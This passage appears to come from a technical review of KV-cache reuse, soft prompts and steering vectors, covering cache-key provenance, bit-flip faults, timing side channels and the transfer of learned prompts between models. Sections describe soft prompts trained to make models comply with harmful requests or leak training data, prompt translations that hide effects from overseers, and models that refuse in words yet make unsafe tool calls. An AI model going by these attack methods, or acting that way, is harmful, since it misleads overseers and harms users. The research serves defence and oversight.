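*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often this happens when models work as agents. The test used 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. The serving program, llama.cpp, always chose the most likely token and handled one request at a time. Without prefix reuse, repeated runs matched exactly, including the reported probabilities. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Most of the increase came from llama.cpp's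 arithmetic for 4-bit weights. When the same 4-bit weights were run with the 16-bit arithmetic, the figure fell to 33.4%.

The changes happened where two tokens were nearly tied. With 4-bit weights, the top token never changed at the 8,038 positions where it led by more than 3 units of raw score. But one changed token can alter a tool call, and the agent then sees a different result and takes different steps.

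This noise did not shift answers in any detectable direction. On 500 GSM8K problems with 4-bit weights, the cached and uncached texts differed on 45.4% of them, but the model solved 459 problems with the cache and 453 without it, a gap that chance could explain. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that foreign state reached a model. To separate the effect of foreign state from this noise, Song and colleagues also ran each model on a cache it had stored itself.

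The noise can also depend on what the server processed earlier. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversations and chooses among them by similarity. Repeating an identical workload on the same server changed 31 of 80 tasks with this store on and one with it off.

### When the lookup key leaves something out

The guarantee for exact prefixes assumes that the same model computed both caches. vLLM checks part of this by including the adapter in its hashes, but Song and colleagues found that the adapter information can be lost when many copies of a model use a shared store.

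Song and colleagues inspected the code of three connectors, the components that link vLLM to shared stores. Each connector computes its own lookup key from the tokens and a few general details, such as the model's name. None received the adapter's identity, the version of the weights, their precision when it differs from the cache's number format, or the label that separates one customer's cache from another's. Two requests with the same tokens could therefore get the same key even if their caches should differ. They confirmed the problem by running two of the connectors, and found similar gaps in SGLang, another serving program. Their tests covered 12 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

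An experiment measured the effect on answers using two adapters trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. One gave the normal labels and the other gave the opposite labels. One worker stored caches using the normal adapter, and another then received the same reviews with the opposite adapter selected. Every request was valid, and nobody attacked the system. On 100 short reviews, the opposite adapter followed its own labelling rule 94% of the time with its own cache but only 64% of the time with the normal adapter's cache. Under that rule, using the normal adapter's cache changed 32 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right.

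On 200 longer reviews, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 71.5%, and 28.5% of the answers switched to the label the first adapter would have given. In a service with several customers, one customer's adapter could influence another's answers this way. These results fit Loos and Eberle's finding that a fine-tune's cache can carry its behaviour.

The effect depended on what the key left out. The table gives accuracy on sentiment tasks, in per cent.

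| What differed | Own cache | Foreign cache |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 100 short reviews | 94 | 64 |
| Weight version, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| Weight precision, 7B model | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Number format of the cache, 0.5B to 14B models | 94.5–97.5 | about 47 |

A mismatch in number format did the most damage, reducing accuracy on reasoning problems to zero, because the receiving worker misread the stored numbers. In another test, a mismatch in weight precision changed 34 of 40 outputs, but Song and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from it.

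The version test also used models trained to disagree. The loss shrank from 14.3 points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4 points for one with 32 billion, and the smaller loss could be chance. When an instruction-tuned model loaded its base model's cache, it scored 94%, the same as with its own cache. So the 30-point drop is probably close to a worst case for accuracy, but none of these tests measured refusals or sycophancy.

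In a controlled test, 33 tokens of foreign state at the start of a 220-token prompt lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%. Replacing the cache for the whole prompt lowered it no further.

How often such mix-ups happen depends on how the operator runs the service. When Song and colleagues filled the store under one configuration and sent the same requests under another, 83.5% of requests loaded state from the wrong configuration. When each worker already had its own recent caches, 1.5% did. A newly started worker has no local caches, so it relies on the store. During a simulated model update, a new worker loaded the old version's state on all 100 requests and scored 73%, compared with 92% when the cache key included the model version.

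### A contract for lookup keys

Song and colleagues propose a rule for what the lookup key must distinguish, which they call the KV provenance contract. Let $\mathrm{KV}(x,c)$ be the cache that configuration $c$ produces for tokens $x$, and $\mathrm{Key}(x,c)$ its lookup key. The contract has two parts, or invariants. The computational invariant requires different caches to have different keys:

$$\mathrm{KV}(x,c_1) \neq \mathrm{KV}(x,c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Key}(x,c_1) \neq \mathrm{Key}(x,c_2)$$

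The permission invariant requires different keys whenever two configurations may not share:

$$\neg\,\mathrm{ShareAllowed}(c_1,c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Key}(x,c_1) \neq \mathrm{Key}(x,c_2)$$

Both are necessary. Two customers who use the same model with the same settings produce identical caches for the same prefix, so the computational invariant alone would let them share a cache.

To meet the contract, the software combines an identity for each setting into one code and adds it to the lookup key. Each identity has to be the same on every worker and change whenever the setting does, so a file name is not enough. One release of SGLang identifies an adapter by its name and location. When Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights without renaming it, the key stayed the same, and the worker loaded 5,376 tokens of the old adapter's cache. Their own implementation for SGLang hashes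 the adapter's contents instead.

They also built a test for settings missing from the cache key. It keeps the tokens fixed, changes one setting, and reports a problem if the cache changes but the key does not. A similar check covers permission to share. The test flagged all five settings they supplied when run with the original key, and only the one they had deliberately left out when run with the new key. It checks only the settings it is given, so it can't find one that nobody thought to supply.

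The new keys prevented every case of unsafe reuse in the tests and still allowed legitimate sharing. Average response times changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. The main drawback is that the caches need more storage, because configurations that used to share one copy now have separate copies. In one test, the caches for four configurations took 856 MB instead of 214 MB. When the extra copies no longer fitted in a fixed amount of space, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

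The contract also rules out some reuse that operators might want. It assigns different keys to caches from weights of different precision, even though mixing them did not measurably reduce accuracy. A system like *DroidSpeak*, which deliberately shares caches between related models, would need its own rule for when sharing is acceptable.

### Reuse at a new position

Exact matching also misses many chances to save work. If a prompt begins with the current time, its first block is different for every request, and so is the hash of every later block. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) simulated 2,500 requests for a set of documents, with 80% of the requests beginning with their own timestamp. With 30 GB of storage, prefix caching could reuse 3.3% of the tokens. A system that stored each document's cache separately and reused it wherever the document appeared could reuse 63.9%.

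The software can correct the document's position by rotating the keys again, as a mapper does, but the influence of the text that preceded the document in the original prompt is harder to remove. The document's tokens attended to that text, so their keys and values also depend on it from the second layer upwards. *KV-LTM* (2026) therefore distinguishes exact-prefix reuse from all methods that move or join cached segments, which do not guarantee the same result as a fresh prefill.

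Ikeda and colleagues found that information from text preceding a cached document can reappear in answers when the cache is reused. For each of 100 family names, they gave the model a prompt containing the name followed by a document. They stored only the document's part of the cache, then used it in a new prompt that did not contain the name. When asked for the name, the model gave the right one at least once in three attempts for 35 of the 100 names. When they computed the document's cache without a name in front, no names appeared.

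Both prompts asked the model to repeat the name, so the rate for ordinary conversations could be much lower. But the test shows that a cache can hold facts that its text does not contain. Someone who read the stored document would not find the name, and could not rebuild the same cache from it alone. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that one user can also influence another user's answers through such a cache.

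To keep private text out of document caches, Ikeda and colleagues compute each cache in a separate request that contains no user text. This protects users better, but the resulting cache doesn't reflect the documents that come before it in the new prompt. On QASPER, a set of questions about single research papers, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers, whether it reused the caches or recomputed them. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model must combine facts from several documents, reusing the caches lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.50.

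*SAFE-KV* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often cache reuse changes a model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The software processed each document with only the instructions before it, at the position it would have in the final prompt. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as with a full prefill for only 47.2% of 500 HotpotQA questions and 37.8% of 500 2WikiMultihopQA questions. In a simpler test, where only one document held the answer, cache reuse did not change the answers with up to four documents.

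Recomputing one document's cache hardly helps when other documents follow it. On 100 of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions, recomputing a selected document's cache raised the share of unchanged answers from 35% to 38%. The caches of the later documents had still been computed without attention to that document. Replacing its cache and those of all later documents raised the share to 97%, but this meant replacing the cache for 79% of the context.

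That repair can take more time than reuse saves. For HotpotQA, the median time before the model could choose its first token was 94 milliseconds with the repair and 66 milliseconds with a full prefill. The repair was faster only in a test with 67 documents, where it preserved 44% of answers. SAFE-KV's rule is to use a full prefill unless tests show that the repair is both faster and faithful, and no workload met both conditions. Requests were run one at a time in these tests, so timings might differ on a busy service. For now, a full prefill is the safer choice when an answer depends on several documents.

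### Corrupted blocks

A cache entry can have the right lookup key and still be wrong if its stored numbers change. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated the smallest possible fault by flipping one bit in one cached value. Hardware errors can flip bits, and researchers have shown that an attacker who shares a graphics processor can sometimes flip them deliberately, though nobody has yet done this to a chosen block in a prefix cache.

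The tests on Qwen3-8B flipped each of the 16 bits in a number, with 150 trials per bit. At 13 of the 16 positions, the output remained coherent in more than 99% of trials. Flipping the least significant bit changes a number by less than 1%, but it still altered the text of 19.8% of answers. Flipping the most significant exponent bit altered 91.9% of answers and usually produced gibberish that simple checks could detect.

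The text can change without the answer becoming wrong. For example, the model suggested "Oxygen" as a label for an atom where it had previously suggested "Helium". Yamamoto and Matsuura did not measure how many answers became incorrect, and ordinary rounding can also change wording this often. But in their setup, repeated runs without a fault always matched, so the flipped bit caused the changes.

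Unlike ordinary noise, a fault in a shared block persists. In tests of two models, its effect did not fade over 100 successive requests. In another test, requests that began with a different prefix were unaffected in all 120 trials. An operator who monitors average quality across the service might therefore miss a fault that affects one group of users every time.

Yamamoto and Matsuura's remedy is a checksum. The software hashes the numbers in each block when it stores them and checks the hash before each reuse. If the hash no longer matches, the software discards the block and recomputes it. In their tests, the check caught all 120 faults they introduced, with no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests and no measurable loss of speed.

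The speed test used a machine whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. On machines without shared memory, the software would have to copy about 2.4 MB for every block it checks, which could be much slower. The check can also miss a fault that occurs after it runs but before the model reads the block. vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. The check could still help catch accidental faults.

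A checksum and a lookup key protect against different errors. The lookup key identifies the inputs that produced a cache, while the checksum shows whether the stored numbers have changed since. A cache from the wrong adapter would pass the checksum, because its numbers have not changed since the worker stored them.

### Leakage through timing

A shared cache can leak information to an observer without changing any answer, because a request that finds its prefix in the cache gets a faster response. Someone who guesses the beginning of another user's prompt can use the response time to judge whether the guess is right. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing difference is clearer with long prefixes and large models, and fades on busy servers. vLLM lets operators add a salt, a value that goes into the first block's hash, so that only requests with the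 same salt share caches. But Song and colleagues found that the shared stores they audited ignored the salt, and an observer could then pick out a user's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time. Separating every user's cache prevents this kind of leak between users, but it also ends useful sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that separation made the delay before the first token 8.3 to 38.9% longer for a 70-billion-parameter model. Slowing down cached responses to hide the timing difference would remove most of the benefit of caching. Chu and colleagues instead keep each block private until a classifier judges it safe to share, while Pennas and colleagues isolate only prefixes with suspicious patterns of reuse. Both methods recover much of the lost speed, but they depend on identifying the risky prefixes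 correctly.

### What to put in the key and the log

An operator can prevent most of these mix-ups by putting the following in the lookup key:

- **The full input:** every token, including the chat template's markers, and a hash of any image.
- **The model:** hashes of the weights and the adapter's contents, plus the precision of the weights and the settings for position encoding.
- **The cache format:** the number format the worker actually uses, since workers started with the same "auto" setting can choose different ones.
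- **Permission to share:** a salt for each customer or group that may share caches.

A store that reuses segments at new positions should also record the text that came before each segment when the model processed it. If it accepts only segments processed after a fixed, public set of instructions, one record can cover them all.

The lookup key prevents wrong matches, but it does not help someone investigate an answer later. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that the cached state is not part of the request, and that responses report at most how many tokens came from the cache. In the version of vLLM it tested, even that count was missing. An operator should therefore log the number of reused tokens and, for each reused block, its lookup key and the worker and request that first stored it. A checksum of the stored numbers would show whether they changed afterwards.

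With those records, an investigator can rebuild an exact-prefix cache from its tokens and compare it with the stored one. In Song and colleagues' offline test of Qwen2.5-0.5B, run in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU, two runs with the same configuration gave identical caches, while changing the adapter shifted some cached values by as much as 1.03. On the GPUs that most services use, the investigator would first have to measure how much two valid caches differ because of rounding. The logs must also be trustworthy, so agents that accept caches from workers they do not control would need signatures too.

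## Soft prompts passed between models

An operator with good logs can rebuild a prefix cache from its tokens, but a soft prompt has no text to rebuild it from. Soft prompts are also hard to oversee because people usually can't translate them into words, and the same soft prompt usually affects different models differently, so testing it on one model isn't enough.

### How training produces a soft prompt

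Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, set out the standard method. Training looks for the vectors that, placed in front of the input, make the desired outputs most likely:

$$\max_{P} \sum_{(X,Y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big(Y \mid [P;X]\big)$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ the desired output, $P$ the soft prompt and $\theta$ the model's fixed weights. Training $P$ requires backpropagation through every layer, so the trainer needs access to the weights.

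The vectors can start as random values or as copies of real token embeddings. For the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers. With 100 vectors, this model matched a fully fine-tuned copy on a set of language tests, and a single vector also gave strong results. Smaller models needed more vectors and did less well.

A soft prompt sets only the input to the first layer, and the model computes everything above it. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) instead train the keys and values at every layer. They found that adjusting them directly was unstable, so a large feedforward network generates them from a smaller matrix during training. Afterwards, the developer discards the network and keeps its output, a learned piece of KV cache.

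In Qwen3-8B, a soft prompt of 20 positions has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. A prefix of the same length has 20 × 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 1,474,560, or 18 times as many. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up 164 kB and the prefix 2.9 MB. When the model processes the soft prompt, it also fills 1,474,560 cache entries, but the 81,920 trained numbers determine all of them. Prefix tuning can set each entry separately, so it can reach cache states that no soft prompt of the same length can produce.

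Very small soft prompts can have large effects. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. The model had to find objects in 20 kinds of specialised images, such as aerial photographs, with ten labelled examples of each kind. The vectors raised its average score from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100. The best LoRA adapter also scored 14.2, but it contained 174.6 million numbers, while the soft prompts averaged 7,168.

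The adapter also lowered the model's score on general questions about images by 35%. The soft prompt changes no weights, so it can't lower performance on requests that don't include it. An operator who removes a soft prompt therefore removes all its influence, except what remains in caches computed with it.

### Whether people can read a soft prompt

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to look up the token whose embedding is nearest to each vector. When Lester and colleagues started training from the words for the possible answers, those words usually remained the nearest tokens. Otherwise they could not interpret the result. The lookup discards almost all the information in a vector, since identifying a token takes only about 17 bits.

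In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi and colleagues proposed that looking up a soft prompt's nearest tokens can give an arbitrarily wrong reading of it. They hypothesized that for any text of the right length, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out that text and whose loss on the task is within a small margin of the best possible. The text could be unrelated to the task or even contradict it. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report that the experiments supported this, with nearest tokens that were often uninformative and sometimes contradictory.

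The image study found somewhat more in the nearest tokens. On nine of its datasets, the model scored 8.9 on average without a prompt and 13.1 with the trained vectors. When the researchers replaced each vector with its nearest token, it scored 9.9. By these averages, the replacement kept about a quarter of the adaptation, though the researchers write that it kept most of it. A reader would also have learned very little from the tokens, because training had started each vector at the embedding of a space character and the nearest tokens stayed close to it.

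Another approach is to ask the model what the vectors mean. The same researchers trained four soft prompts that made a small model add or multiply a list of numbers without any instruction, with 86 to 100% accuracy. The nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of unrelated scripts, but it usually named the right operation if a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training. It was worst at identifying a prompt for single-digit addition, which it often described as continuing a sequence, although it solved 96% of the sums.

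This suggests that some soft prompts make sense only in the context they were made for. It also creates a risk, because a model that sees the context can work out a plausible task without the soft prompt. For the image tasks, the researchers had the model describe the objects it was detecting and turned the descriptions into a written instruction, which scored 12.5 across all 20 datasets. The same procedure without the soft prompt produced an instruction that scored 12.2, so very little of the first instruction came from the vectors.

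Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. They made soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce each task's written description from its vectors. To test a translation, they gave it to the original model as an ordinary prompt. On tasks the translator had not seen, the original model's outputs scored 0.70 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outputs when it was given the soft prompts, and 0.22 when it was given the translations, about 32% of the soft prompts' score. An earlier method, InSPEcT, which inserts the soft prompt's activations into a request for a description, reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

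The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. Correct task descriptions written by people scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so most of the loss comes from replacing the vectors with a task description, even a correct one. A soft prompt can encode how to do the task, including details such as the expected form of the answer, and the descriptions in the training data left most of that out.

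The translator also made mistakes that were hard to spot. One soft prompt made a model rate film reviews on a five-point scale from terrible to great, but the translator fluently described it as sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. An overseer who had only the translation would have no reason to doubt it. Because every training example paired a soft prompt with an accurate description of its task, the translator never learned to report a second, hidden effect.

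### Why a soft prompt usually fails on another model

Software can often load a soft prompt into the wrong model without an error, because the vectors only have to be the right length. For a prefix, the caches have to match in shape, and *Think Before You Speak* (2026) notes that those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B do. But the same numbers may still represent something quite different in the receiving model.

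Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with a simple model that turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. They then build a second model that uses rotated vectors, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and weights rotated to match, $Q^\top w$. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input. Now suppose someone adds the same vector $\delta$ to the internal state of each. The first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and the second's by

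$$(Q^\top w) \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The rotation no longer cancels. Suppose $\delta$ increases the first model's output more than any other vector of the same length, and $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions. The ratio of the effect on the second model to the effect on the first then has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{H}$. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that standard deviation is 1/64, so the effect on the second model is typically less than 2% as large and equally likely to go in either direction. Text avoids this problem because each model looks up tokens in its own embedding table, which puts them in its own coordinates.

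Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on eight language models, divided into three groups by embedding width. They trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then loaded them into the other models in its group. Most of the prompts had no effect on those models. The internal states of separately developed models had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, meaning the same text produced vectors pointing in nearly unrelated directions.

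Another measure, CKA, compares how a set of texts is arranged inside each model and ignores rotations. It was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of separately developed models. CKA tends to be high when computed from few texts, and this test used 100. But the result fits the idea that two models can organise texts in much the same way yet be unable to use each other's soft prompts. An overseer who wants to predict transfer should therefore use a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

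Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. Their soft prompts also varied a lot in strength between training runs, even on the model used to train them, which limits what we can conclude from the failures.

### When transfer works

Soft prompts can transfer between models that already share coordinates. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, producing 13 closely related models with cosine similarities above 0.9. Soft prompts transferred consistently between them, and many worked as well on the receiver as on the sender. But the fine-tuning lasted at most 800 steps, and longer training could move the models further apart.

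It is less certain that soft prompts work on a new version of a model. The image researchers loaded their Qwen3-VL-8B soft prompts into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without changing them. The new model's average score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, which closed about 17% of the gap to the 14.7 that the original model scored with the same prompts. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and fell by an average of 3.1 on the other 7. A fair coin would land heads at least 13 times out of 20 about 13% of the time, so the evidence that these prompts help the new model is weak.

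The evidence is much stronger that the vectors transfer better than a description of them. On the new model, the raw vectors beat the written instructions derived from them on 18 of the 20 datasets, which would happen by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. The instructions averaged 9.3, slightly less than the model's reported score with no prompt. The paper gives the vectors' average as 11.6 in this comparison but 10.7 elsewhere, and does not explain the difference. The result matters for oversight because a written version can miss influence that the vectors still have on a different model.

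Fitting a connection between two models makes transfer more reliable. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) gave each model one translator into a shared cache space and another out of it. To transfer a soft prompt, the sender processes it and passes on the resulting cache of keys and values, which the two models' translators convert for the receiver much as a mapper would.

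They tested this with two small Gemma-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each task, a model answered under a hidden text prompt, and the soft prompt had to reproduce that prompt's effect from the answers alone. After training the translators on 5,800 such tasks, they tested them on 200 new ones. The translated soft prompts worked much better than random vectors and almost as well as soft prompts trained directly on the receiver.

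In a separate test on ordinary text, Dery and colleagues passed caches between two models that differed only in their starting weights. Without translation, the loss in one direction rose from 3.09 to 4.94. A linear map brought it back to 3.09. This supports the geometric explanation, since a linear map can undo a rotation. But the researchers trained the map to improve predictions, so it may have done more than change coordinates.

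Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, move soft prompts from a small model to a large one. A company compresses its model by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and sends the small model to a customer. The customer trains a soft prompt on private data and returns only the vectors. The company then adjusts the vectors on public text to minimise

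$$(1-\alpha)\,D(\text{outputs}) + \alpha\,D(\text{changes})$$

The first term measures how far the large model's predictions with the prompt are from the small model's. The second compares how much the prompt changes each model's predictions, which helps when the small model is not very accurate. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The table gives Llama-2-7B's accuracy, in per cent, on four text classification tasks. The small model was a two-layer version of Llama-2-7B. For the adjusted prompts, the table shows the better result from two public datasets.

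| Task | No prompt | Small model's prompt, unchanged | Adjusted prompt | Prompt trained on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Tweet | 44.5 | 41.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| AriseTV | 76.6 | 54.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| MPQA | 53.1 | 33.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 |

Without adjustment, every soft prompt made the large model perform worse than it did with no prompt, even though distillation had pushed the two models' internal vectors closer together. Similar coordinates are therefore not always enough for a soft prompt to transfer. The small model processed the prompt with 2 layers and the large one with 32, so the same vectors could have different effects in later layers. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues' fine-tunes shared both their coordinates and nearly all of their computation.

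Distillation still helped the prompts transfer. Wang and colleagues trained another two-layer model on the same books without having it imitate the large one. With its own soft prompt for SST-2, this model was about as accurate as the distilled model (78.2% compared with 78.8%). After transfer and adjustment, however, its prompt reached only 85.4%, compared with 90.0% for the distilled model's prompt. On the Tweet task, the gap was 15.5 points.

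Direct transfer therefore works best between models that share a coordinate system and most of their computation. Otherwise, the transfer has to be fitted using the receiving model, which produces a new state that must be tested separately.

### Checking a soft prompt before use

Soft prompts are small enough that an operator can keep a copy of each one and check its hash against a list of approved files before each use. The image prompts took up 18 to 50 kB, compared with 666 MB for the adapter that matched them. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not what it does.

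To find out whether a soft prompt is harmful, the operator has to run it on the model that will use it. Most of the soft prompts that Gupta and colleagues trained to produce harmful answers would have looked harmless on a separately developed model, even one with the same embedding width. But if a prompt is harmful on one fine-tuned model, the operator should assume that it is also harmful on closely related models.

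The test should use the service's template because wording can change the results. In the arithmetic experiment, the model got some products wrong when the researchers put the same multiplication vectors into a differently worded request. The test should also cover more than the intended task. In *CoSPED*, Yang, Fok and Thing (2026) trained soft prompts that led the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to reproduce 50 tokens of its training data exactly in 65.2% of test cases. A check of ordinary accuracy could easily miss such an effect.

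Shared cache spaces increase the number of combinations to test. Ten models need only 20 translators, but these create 90 routes from one model to another. When Dery and colleagues added a fourth model to a group of three, it could also exchange caches with a model that its translators had never been trained with, and the results were only slightly worse. A new model can therefore start receiving soft prompts over routes that nobody has tested.

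Serving software can also hide a change to a soft prompt. The image researchers added their vectors to the model's embedding table as new tokens so that an unmodified vLLM could use them. A request then contains only the placeholder for each vector. If an operator retrains the vectors but keeps the placeholders, the request log looks the same. A shared cache store could also return state computed with the old vectors, since the stores that Song and colleagues audited did not include the weight version in their keys. Adding a hash of the vectors to both the log and the cache key would prevent both problems.

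## Activations and steering vectors moved between models

A soft prompt enters a model at the first layer, so the receiver does all the processing, whereas an activation enters at a later layer, after another model has done part of the processing. Researchers move two things this way. One is a direction that stands for a behaviour, such as answering in German, and software can add it to any input. The other is the activation from one input, which holds content, such as the city a person is in. A direction transfers if it changes the receiver's behaviour across many inputs, while content transfers only if the receiver can use a fact it did not already have.

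### How to make a steering vector

The usual recipe is a difference of means. A researcher collects one set of texts that show a behaviour, $D_+$, and another set that do not, $D_-$. The model processes them all, and software records the residual vector $h(x)$ for each text at one layer and one token position, often the last. The steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

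Steering software adds $\alpha v$ to the residual vector at the chosen layer, usually at every token. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, made the German direction by pairing questions and answers in German with the same ones in English, so that the topics would cancel and mainly the language would remain.

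Steering vectors work better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more likely to succeed when the activation differences between the two texts in each pair point in similar directions across pairs. If the directions vary widely, the steering vector, which is their average, describes the behaviour poorly.

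The best direction for steering may also differ from the best direction for detecting the same concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The best detectors scored a random example of the concept above a random counterexample 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best detector changed the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. A good detector gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which can turn it away from the direction that changes behaviour.

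### How to map a direction to another model

Two models usually have different coordinates and often different widths, so software has to translate the direction:

1. Both models process the same harmless texts, and software records their activations at one chosen layer in each.
2. It fits a formula that predicts the receiver's activation from the sender's, $h_R \approx W h_S + b$, usually by ridge regression, as in the linear cache mappers.
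3. It multiplies the sender's direction by the matrix, $v_R = W v_S$.
4. It rescales the result to a standard length, and the researcher chooses a strength by testing the receiver.

The offset $b$ drops out in step 3 because a direction is a difference between two activations, and both contain the same offset:

$$(W h_+ + b) - (W h_- + b) = W(h_+ - h_-)$$

For example, suppose the sender's average activations are $h_+ = (3, 1)$ with the behaviour and $h_- = (1, 2)$ without it, so $v_S = (2, -1)$. Suppose the fit gives

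$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -10 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full formula sends $h_+$ to $(-4, 9)$ and $h_-$ to $(-8, 8)$. Their difference is $(4, 1)$, which equals $W v_S$ without the offset. Mistakenly adding $b$ to the direction would give $(-6, 6)$, which points more than 90 degrees away from the correct direction.

An activation from a single input is a location rather than a difference between activations, so a formula fitted with an offset has to include that offset when translating the activation to another model.

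### How well directions transfer

Fitting the matrix may not require paired texts when the models belong to the same family. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (March 2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues fitted it using only the models' unembedding tables. An unembedding table holds one vector for each token, and the model scores each possible next token by comparing its final state with that token's vector. They matched 100,000 tokens between two tables and applied the resulting matrix to steering vectors from middle layers.

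Researchers moved steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. They measured how likely the larger model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases, the moved vectors had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. Vectors moved between GPT-2 models also reduced toxic text about as well as the receiving model's own vectors in most cases.

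Lee and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so part of a vector inserted early can remain at the end, where the unembedding table converts it into token scores. If two models' unembedding tables arrange the same tokens similarly, a matrix fitted between the tables should preserve that part. The arrangements were similar within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but much less similar within Gemma 2, which the steering tests did not include. The method also depends on the models sharing a vocabulary.

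Fitting the map on activations avoids that requirement. Oozeer and colleagues did this in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that learned maps can carry safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. According to *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026), Oozeer and colleagues mapped a single pair of layers. They checked the map by replacing the receiver's activation with the mapped one and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed.

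Sadeghi and Becker measured how much of the steering effect remains when directions are moved between model families. They fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between their three models, which gave 12 tests. The moved directions had 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Detectors kept 81 to 91% of their accuracy above chance, a larger share than steering kept in 11 of the 12 tests. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because detectors near the maximum score have little room to differ. On a scale without this ceiling, detectors kept 65 to 79% and did better than steering in 9 tests. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral ones, so a better map might carry over more of the steering effect.

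A mapped direction can work even if it differs considerably from the receiver's own. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved emotion directions between models that take both images and text. In four pairings, the mapped text directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29 to the receiver's own, yet they still steered toward the intended emotions. At a cosine of 0.25, the vector's component along the receiver's own direction is a quarter of its length, so steering with four times the strength gives the same push in that direction. The rest of the vector does little harm if the receiver is insensitive to it.

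### Directions for unsafe tool calls

Models that can call tools sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but make the harmful call anyway. In the PRISM experiments, Bonás and colleagues looked in a small model for a direction associated with such calls, then mapped it to a larger model in the same family.

They ran each harmful request four times and recorded the fraction of responses $z_i$ that contained an unsafe call. Within each language, they then weighted each request's activation $h_i$ by how far its fraction was from the average:

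$$d \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)\, h_i$$

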